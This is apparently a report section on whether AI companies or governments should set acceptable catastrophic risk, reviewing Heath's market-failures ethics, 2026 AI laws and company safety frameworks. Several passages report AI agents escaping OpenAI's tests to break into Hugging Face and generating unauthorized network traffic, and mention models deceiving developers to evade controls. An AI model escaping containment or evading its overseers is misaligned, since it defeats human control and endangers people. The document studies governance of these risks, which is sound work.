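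A public price would still permit the gamble whenever the gain was large enough. In the bottom row of the table, the step passes even at $10 million a life. People who think a company may not buy the right to endanger strangers will want a stricter rule, and Endörfer and Larue (2024) propose one in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* They agree with Heath that mutual benefit justifies trade, but they would also ban discrimination and the exploitation of market failures that foreseeably cause serious harm to others. Workers might reasonably tolerate some harmless air pollution from a steel mill that gives them good jobs, whether or not the amount is efficient. Endörfer and Larue judge an arrangement by whether it is justifiable to each person it affects, so a large gain to some people does not automatically outweigh a grave loss to others.

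This rule suits catastrophic risk better than "minimize externalities" does, because the manager can apply it without putting a price on anyone's life. Whether it forbids the step in the example is less clear. The developer foresees a *risk* of serious harm, but in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 nobody dies. The company could tell each person before the release that the danger to him was tiny, but after a catastrophe it could not justify the release to the families of the 82 million dead. Endörfer and Larue leave open whether people's consent matters before the event or after it, and the answer determines whether the rule forbids a gamble of this kind.

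They also hold that whether people should tolerate a market failure depends on how its burdens compare with its benefits, and that regulation can help determine which failures are tolerable. Their rule therefore still requires weighing, but only to decide how much risk counts as serious, which a state can do once for a whole industry.

### Rules for perfect markets in an imperfect world

Several critics think that Heath's duties would not apply even if somebody supplied the missing numbers. They rely on the general theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. According to the theory, removing one imperfection from a market that has several can make the outcome less efficient. In Moriarty's example, a government subsidizes oil, gas and coal, which leads people to use too much of them. Adding a subsidy for solar power might do more good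 than ending one of the existing subsidies, although it adds another imperfection.

Heath's duties can conflict in the same way. Suppose a developer has a monopoly and charges so much that few people use its model. Each additional user would gain $20 more than it costs to serve him, but would also create $30 of risk for outsiders. On Heath's account, the developer should not use its market power this way, but the high price also limits the risk to outsiders. If the developer lowers the price, society loses $10 for every new user.

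In *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, Steinberg (2017) concludes that Heath's theory gives managers no substantive guidance. Real markets never meet all the conditions of the theorem, and meeting as many of the remaining conditions as possible does not produce the most efficient result. Moriarty, who thinks the theory describes how people should behave in an impossible world, reaches nearly the same conclusion.

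Heath accepts the economics and gives his own example, that a country with one tariff may be better off with some additional ones. He replies by starting from single exchanges instead of the whole economy. He argues that every voluntary exchange benefits both sides, and that a company is a custodian of resources that exist to meet people's needs, so it should not waste them. The conditions of perfect competition then serve as rules of thumb for spotting profits that a company probably should not make.

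Moriarty answers that judging exchanges one at a time does not justify Heath's rules. People who buy from two companies that have fixed their prices are better off than if they had bought nothing, yet Heath forbids price-fixing. If Heath replies that price-fixing is bad for society as a whole, he is back to judging the whole economy, where the theory of the second best applies. Moriarty allows that the rules might still be good rules of thumb, but he wants evidence for each. For instance, a duty to share all private information with trading partners might leave people worse off, because nobody would pay for research they had to give away.

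Moriarty is right about price-fixing and tariffs, but his criticism is much weaker when applied to a risk of mass death. The theory of the second best shows that removing an imperfection *might* fail to help. In the $20 billion example, that would require keeping the safeguard to cause some other loss of more than $62 billion, with each life valued at $10 million, and someone would have to identify that loss. Heath's point about single exchanges doesn't excuse the developer either, since the people it might kill are not parties to the exchange.

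The critics' argument does apply to catastrophic risk, though, when a more reckless rival would otherwise take the market. Suppose the rival has a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing the same catastrophe, and the developer's release would win enough customers to cut that chance to 1 in 10,000. The release adds its own 1 in 10,000 chance, so the total falls from 3 to 2 in 10,000, which saves 8,200 lives on average. If the rival's chance falls only to 2.5 in 10,000, the total rises to 3.5 in 10,000, and the release causes 4,100 more deaths on average. A duty that depends on efficiency alone would favor the release in the first case and forbid it in the second.

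### When law and conscience both fall short

Heath relies on the state to correct market failures and on managers' ethics to deal with the rest. Endörfer and Larue argue that this combination often achieves nothing, because whether it works depends on why the failure arose. If managers know they are exploiting a failure and don't care, appeals to ethics will not move them. If nobody knows what the efficient outcome would be, neither a regulator nor a well-meaning manager can aim at it. They find that ethics is enough on its own only when managers are willing to behave well but haven't learned the rules. They conclude that Heath's rules lose their moral force, since markets will almost never become efficient in the way he hopes.

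The argument about unwilling managers is not persuasive. A duty does not lapse because some people ignore it, and an industry usually contains both careful and careless companies. Restraint can also do good in a market that is not fully efficient. A developer that keeps its safeguard saves 8,200 lives on average, however inefficient the rest of the economy is, unless a rival adds enough risk to offset the gain.

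Their point about ignorance is much stronger. They describe a company that dumps toxic waste into a river and harms its own customers downstream. Stopping all the dumping may not be efficient, because the customers might prefer slightly dirtier water and cheaper goods. To find the right amount, the company would have to know what price its customers would accept for the pollution. Only a market in pollution could reveal that price, and the problem arose because there is no such market.

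A developer of frontier AI has even less evidence to work from, because an AI catastrophe has no precedent. Mejia and Mass add that few managers have the training in economics, political theory and moral philosophy needed to recognize a morally objectionable market failure. A regulator can hire people with that training, but nobody knows the true probability of catastrophe, so it would also have to weigh interests under deep uncertainty. Public regulation would at least stop each company from making its own guess and profiting from a low one.

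Endörfer and Larue also describe a harm that Heath's approach would permit even in a perfect market. Ann grows red apples and Bob grows blue ones. Buyers come to prefer blue apples, the price of red apples collapses, and Ann, who has no savings, starves. Bob has exploited no market failure, because he harmed her only through a change in prices. A translator who loses her living to a cheap AI model is in a similar position. Heath answers that the state can redistribute money to people like Ann, which is a reasonable division of labor when the loss is income.

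### Whether managers need a special theory to avoid killing people

In *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach*, Marc Cohen and Dean Peterson (2019) object that Heath makes business ethics too narrow. They argue that markets are good because they satisfy consumers' preferences, but that people have to weigh this moral benefit against other moral considerations.

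This objection is strong in the $20 billion example. If $1 million is the right value for a life, the step is efficient, and Heath's rule gives the manager no reason to refuse it. Cohen and Peterson let her say that it would still be wrong to endanger people who get nothing in return. However, they would have her weigh the economic benefit against every other value at stake, which is a larger task than Heath gives her and closer to a legislator's. Their remedy improves the content of business ethics but gives up the division of labor that was supposed to keep managers out of such decisions.

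Endörfer and Larue report an objection from the philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh, who questions whether markets are special, since love affairs, lawsuits and many other parts of life are competitive too. Two men courting the same woman may each try to be more charming, but neither may poison his rival, and nobody needs a theory of the purpose of courtship to see why. Christopher McMahon had already proposed duties much like Heath's in 1981, but, as Moriarty explains, he also held that principles of ordinary morality such as "do no harm" can override them.

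Heath has written that, for market transactions, his efficiency rules are "pretty much all there is to business ethics." Moriarty observes that Heath never explains what "pretty much" leaves out. If it leaves out the duty not to kill strangers, Heath can accept most of Hsieh's objection with little damage to his theory. If not, his theory oddly explains why the act in the example is wrong. He objects to profiting from market failures because doing so undermines the social benefits that justify seeking profit. But a government laboratory that released the same model without the safeguard would make no profit, and it would still wrong the same people in the same way.

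Mejia and Mass find a similar oddity in Heath's treatment of lying. Heath allows a salesperson to deceive a customer as long as the lie does not damage trust so badly that people stop trading. They reply that no customer would forgive a lie just because people kept trading. Likewise, people killed in a catastrophe would have a complaint of their own, whatever happened to the economy.

Of these objections, the appeal to ordinary morality bears most directly on catastrophic risk. It explains why the victims matter without relying on efficiency or on how well markets work. But like the side constraint against endangering people, it rules out taking a 1 in 10 risk without settling whether 1 in 10,000 is too high.

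## What AI law decided and what it left to companies by December 2026

By December 2026, none of the main laws on frontier AI had set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, though a legislature could decide, for example, whether 1 in 10,000 is too high. The laws require developers to assess the gravest risks, write down how they will manage them and report serious incidents, but each developer still chooses how much risk of catastrophe to accept.

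The table compares four sets of binding rules and one voluntary agreement.

| Rules | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who outside the company can stop a release | Whose losses count | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | The company, but regulators can object | The European Commission | People in the EU | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
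| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The company | Nobody | Anyone killed or badly hurt, and owners of damaged property | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The company | Nobody | The same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's generative AI rules, in force since August 2023 | The state for content, the company for catastrophe | Regulators | The Chinese state, public and users | Depends on other laws |
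| White House Accord of September 2026, voluntary | The company | Nobody | Not specified | None |

### Europe lets regulators object

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose AI for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the leading developers' best models exceed. Developers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, when they know they are building such a model, according to the Commission's guidance. They must also assess and mitigate the risks.

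In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how to meet these duties. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, and to go ahead with a model only if the risk meets them. The criteria must cover dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, but the code sets no maximum probability for any of them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, while Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

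The European Commission can still intervene. According to its *Article 93* page, it may request safeguards when an evaluation of a model raises "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

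These powers suit a model on sale much better than one still in development. Developers do not need a license to release a model. Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run, although the Commission might argue that a pause counts as a safeguard. The power to withdraw a model applies to the European market, so it has little effect on a model that a company uses only in its American offices.

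The break-in at Hugging Face exposed this problem because OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own tests. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. Lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches.

A recall also comes late. It cannot retrieve a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

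### California and New York hold companies to their own rules

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both rely on a frontier safety framework, a company's published rules on which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

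The New York State Senate (2026) bill that amended the RAISE Act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework explaining how it defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model crosses them. The developer must also review its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The bill sets no minimum standard for the thresholds or the safeguards.

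New York can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. That partly answers Jensen's complaint about managers with several objectives, since a manager who has published a threshold can't quietly choose another after seeing the test results. She can still change it openly, as long as the developer publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days, and the bill gives the state no power to reject it.

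A developer could announce that it would accept a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe and still comply with the RAISE Act, as long as it described the danger truthfully and fully followed its framework. Other laws, including the law of negligence, would still apply because the Act leaves them in place.

New York nearly set a limit of its own. The version of the bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of serious harm, according to the law firm Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). The limit was public, though vague, and courts would have had to work out what "unreasonable" meant. Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*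 (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them in March 2026. Lawmakers could have met her objection by defining an unreasonable risk, but they removed the ban.

The changes also lowered the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The developer in the earlier example could gain $20 billion by leaving out a safeguard. New York could fine it for that only if its framework had promised the safeguard, and the maximum fine for a first violation would be one dollar for every $20,000 gained. Bad publicity might well cost the company more than the fine, particularly if it has just sold shares to the public.

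Neither state can halt a training run or a release for being too dangerous. New York forbids large developers to build or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that at most AI laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". This is a fair description of American law, though it understates the Commission's power over sales in Europe.

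Illinois has passed a similar law that adds independent compliance audits and takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second RAISE Act in New York would require audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit how much computing power AI companies use. Such a limit would restrain training itself, but the proposal is not law.

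### Washington relies on voluntary commitments

Congress could override all these state laws, with or without passing a national law to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to discourage the states with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the order as an attempt to take control of AI regulation away from the states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after Trump issued this one.

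In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). But Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI at the end of October, and that governors who had signed AI laws admitted the federal government could do much more than they could.

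The executive branch has mostly asked companies to cooperate voluntarily. An executive order in early June led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models, which the White House and the leading companies settled at a meeting in August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government had not published the framework. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies wrote to Trump asking him to release it. If the framework set an acceptable level of risk, the people bearing that risk could not find out what it was.

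On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The Accord commits them to internal controls and independent audits. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation.

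The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met officials again on December 3. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, lists what they agreed. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models by December 31, 2026. It is also to announce by then how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. "Minimum internal standards" for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by then.

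Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. The published commitments also don't specify how strict the minimum standards have to be, or what happens if an auditor finds that a company has not met them. A company could meet every deadline by hiring a lenient auditor to check undemanding standards.

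The Accord still has some value, even though a signatory can currently break its promise without breaking the law. It will put auditors inside companies that had been free to refuse them. Rosenbacke and colleagues also observe that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks, and that legislatures made it binding only later.

### China tests models before launch

China comes closest to requiring permission. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can use these requirements to keep a chatbot off the market, and they can suspend one that breaks the rules.

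A 2024 technical standard sets pass marks for these assessments. A model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions and refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should not answer.

These figures concern what a model writes, and much of the list of forbidden content is political. The Interim Measures require models to uphold "core socialist values". A model could get a perfect score and still be able to break out of a test environment. The measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they would not stop a dangerous training run. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for better monitoring of AI risks but set no limit on them.

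Of these rules, China's therefore give the government the strongest power to block a release. But China has no public limit on the risk of catastrophe, and its citizens have little chance to argue about where to set one.

### Whose losses the laws count

The European definition of systemic risk, set out in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The list is broad, but the Commission can demand safeguards only against a risk "at Union level". A danger that threatened only people elsewhere, such as the farmer in Malawi, would not qualify.

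The American definitions cover a narrower range of harms but a broader range of victims. New York counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. California uses much the same threshold, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

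New York's text does not require the fifty people to live in any particular place, so deaths abroad count toward the threshold as much as deaths in New York. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count toward making an incident catastrophic. The text also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, including many military uses.

But these definitions only identify the dangers a developer must examine, not how much each person's interests should count. An accident that kills sixty people and one that kills everybody fall into the same legal category, and neither state requires stricter safeguards against the second. No American or European rule specifies how to weigh the patients a model might save against the people it might kill, or requires the developer to ask either group. New York's definition doesn't mention future generations. So the laws largely leave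 managers to balance stakeholders' interests, which Heath wanted to keep them from doing.

People injured by a model cannot sue under the RAISE Act. Only the state can bring a case under it, although victims keep any rights they have under other laws.

### Measuring the lag

Regulatory lag is the time between when a risk appears and when a binding rule addresses it. Nobody can say exactly when the risk from frontier AI appeared, but the time from a law's proposal to its enforcement is easy to measure and gives a lower bound on the lag.

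The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act in April 2021. The original proposal contained no such rules, so a somewhat fairer starting point is June 2023, when the European Parliament called for duties on the developers of these models, about 38 months before the Commission could enforce them. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, so it will have taken about 22 months to come into force.

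AI has been changing quickly by comparison. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to still have a 50% chance of completing it. It calls this the model's "time horizon". In November 2026, METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

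| Delay | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, from bill to force | 22 | 6.1 | about 70-fold |
| EU duties on general-purpose models, from Parliament's position to enforcement | 38 | 10.6 | about 1,500-fold |

The last column shows what would happen if the trend held while a *new* law took as long as these did. It does not describe the past, because progress was slower in earlier years. In March 2025, when legislators introduced the RAISE Act, METR put the longest time horizon at about an hour. By November 2026, weeks before the Act was to take effect, public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks.

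A time horizon also measures ability, not danger. A model that can work on a programming task for 27 hours is not 27 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as one that can work for an hour. The risk could be much more than 27 times as high if some attack takes a day of skilled work, or hardly higher if good safeguards have been added in the meantime.

The same arithmetic applies to deadlines within a law. New York requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but at METR's rate a horizon would grow tenfold in that time. Developers must also report on models they use internally, by default every three months, during which a horizon would nearly double. They must summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new frontier model, so the public does not have to wait for the yearly review, but those assessments depend on frameworks that could be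 out of date.

If a rule must limit a risk to count as addressing it, no jurisdiction in the table has a rule that addresses the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the lag is still growing.

### Slow procedure

Some of this delay comes from how governments ordinarily work. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul took six months to sign it and another three to sign the amendments, which gave companies nine months to prepare. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office that will oversee them got its first full-time employee in September 2026. The office opened its registration portal in November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

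In Europe, AI developers had legal duties for a year before the Commission could punish them for violations. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety. The Commission wanted 38 more people to help with enforcement but had to wait for the EU's 2027 budget.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information only three weeks after its powers began. The Office has moved more slowly on the break-ins. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, and the Office contacted the companies for details in October. *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet Yicai on December 5, relays an account that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

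Governments can work faster than this. China published a draft of its Interim Measures in April 2023 and put the final version into force that August. But democracies are slower partly because they give people a chance to object, which is also part of the reason to trust them with the decision. Hiring inspectors before a law takes effect would save time without reducing anyone's chance to object.

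### Missing knowledge

More staff would not help officials who don't know what rule to write. The World Internet Conference's experts concluded in a 2026 report that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophic AI risk remain poorly understood. Developers have the same difficulty with their own models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

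New York's reporting rule would not have closed that gap. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but that period starts only when the developer decides that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The break-in might not have qualified. Because nobody was hurt, it would probably have had to count as a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute whether it did.

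*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concludes that regulation should start with transparency because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing today's safety techniques into law. A statute that required a particular test could be useless within a year and might stop developers from using a better one.

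The argument is weaker against a limit on the risk itself. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. The goal does not depend on how a reactor works, so it can stay the same when engineers change the design. A legislature could likewise set a maximum chance of an AI catastrophe, because it can decide how much danger people should have to accept without knowing how dangerous a given model is.

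Checking whether a developer had met such a limit would be very hard, because nobody has failure rates for AI like those engineers have for a reactor's pumps and valves. Even so, the limit would force the developer to defend its estimate against a standard it had not chosen. Missing knowledge explains much better why governments can't yet enforce a precise limit than why they haven't stated one.

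### A decision not to regulate

In Washington, the administration relied on voluntary commitments mainly by choice. It told agencies in January 2025 to remove barriers to AI, tried to discourage state laws that December, and settled on the commitments in 2026. It had the time and expert advice to propose binding rules, and state legislatures with far smaller staffs had already written some.

The causes can overlap. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay depended on whether technical standards were ready and would not affect the powers over general-purpose models. The standards were unfinished for reasons of procedure and knowledge, but postponing the rules instead of enforcing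 them without the standards was a decision. New York's removal of its ban on unreasonable risk was also a decision, even if the reason was uncertainty about what "unreasonable" meant.

Pressure from abroad can produce such decisions too. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Officials who expect retaliation may go easier on American AI companies without announcing a policy change.

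Which of these causes is at work matters for the public-regulation argument. If a legislature is slow or ignorant, nobody with public authority has yet weighed the interests at stake. A government that deliberately chooses self-regulation has used its authority, but the American government has decided only that companies should make the choice, not that a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

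## How AI companies have used the discretion left to them

Governments have mostly let developers choose how much catastrophic risk to accept, so the developers' record is a rough test of the claim that nobody can hold managers to account for balancing many people's interests. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a manager answerable if she has to explain a decision, but accountable only if the explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty. The leading AI companies now explain a good deal, but outsiders can seldom do much about an explanation they find inadequate.

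### How a safety framework sets its thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, matches safeguards to four dangerous abilities a model might have: helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, replacing the rare experts needed to invent new ones, sabotaging an organization that relies heavily on it, and automating research, including AI research. The policy sets no maximum chance of catastrophe for any of them.

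Until February 2026, Anthropic's own rules could, on paper, stop it from going ahead with a model. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time.

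The February rewrite dropped that commitment. Anthropic now sets out the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but says it cannot promise to follow them if other companies do not. It commits to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also commits to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has it under control, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. It remains free to pause at other times.

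Anthropic defends changing its 2023 promise to pause by arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both arguments have merit. A pause by one company might leave the world no safer, but competition was just as foreseeable in 2023. The company had always been free to revise its policy, so people who relied on it could not enforce it.

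### Who can change or waive the rules

At Anthropic, the people who run the company also judge whether its models are safe enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, approve each risk report and any release plans that depend on it. The officer also decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has some power over these decisions. Anthropic says the Trust's job is to select directors and advise the company on how to pursue its public mission.

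| Decision | Who makes it | The Trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model's risks are acceptable | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the decision afterward |
| The same, when the case depends heavily on the risks competitors already pose | The same two, with the board and the Trust | Can refuse |
| Changing the policy | The board, on a proposal from the same two | Gives advice |
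| Choosing outside reviewers | The company, after consulting the board | Can refuse |

The Trust can veto decisions that depend on competitors. This is a real check, because "a rival would do it anyway" is probably the easiest excuse for a manager to make. But the Trust cannot veto a change to the policy itself.

Anthropic published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and the July version was still current on December 2, according to its website. Some changes tightened control over managers. In April, for example, the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. Other changes are harder to judge. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests, which may well be true, but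 a regulator would not normally let a company that missed a deadline set itself a longer one.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives outsiders little extra power. The company is incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Delaware allows only shareholders to sue such a corporation for failing to balance the interests it is meant to serve, which excludes people like the farmer in Malawi. If the corporation is listed, the shareholders must own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

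The Trust's power over the board also has limits. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the Trust could elect four of the seven directors in October 2026, but one of its seats was empty and the chief executive could break a tie. The agreement governing the Trust is not public, so outsiders cannot read the terms on which others might dissolve it.

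Anthropic's planned share sale would not give public investors much control either. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company created five classes of common stock and is selling only one to the public. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a single special share would give the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the Trust would elect most of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

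This structure would protect managers from investors who object, whether the managers want to give up profit for safety or take more risk. Anthropic's founders would largely be free of shareholders' control by design, which is the outcome Jensen feared.

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware's attorney general published the conditions on which she agreed not to oppose the change. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns.

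These conditions partly answer Jensen because they establish which goal directors must put first when safety and profit conflict. They also came from a public official, not from the company alone. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start, and the foundation owned about a quarter of the company, so it stood to gain from the company's growth.

### What outsiders can verify

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well the 16 signatories kept them, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

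Companies scored worst on their commitment to secure model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. But a zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, and the companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. Some signatories also built few models, so they had few weights to protect. The scores are therefore better evidence of what the public could check than of what the companies did. The White House had not set up a system to monitor the commitments, so the public had little other evidence of whether companies kept them.

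Safety frameworks ought to be easier to judge, since companies write them partly to show others how they manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%.

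A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. Some of it may be natural for a young industry judged against practices that nuclear engineers developed over decades. The evaluation covered only what companies had written, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. It also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

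The details resemble what Jensen's argument would predict. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. Several judged their own risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits. A manager could defend almost any decision as consistent with such rules.

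Companies also choose which dangers to discuss. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 of the next 900, looking for any acknowledgement of 24 risks from AI. Of the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none. Thirteen of the largest 100 developed general-purpose AI. Of those 13, 11 acknowledged that AI might discriminate against people, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the goals of the people who design or use it.

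The researchers compared these results with their survey of 272 AI experts, described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Over three anonymous rounds in late 2025, the experts rated each risk, saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. They assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to public bodies such as governments and regulators, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. Yet companies were no more likely to acknowledge a risk when the experts had rated them highly responsible for it.

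The survey does not establish who should weigh people's interests. Its measure of responsibility combined who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose inaction would let the harm happen. A developer could rank high on all three and still have no right to decide how much danger everyone else must accept. The experts' view that both developers and governments are responsible is consistent with dividing the duties between them.

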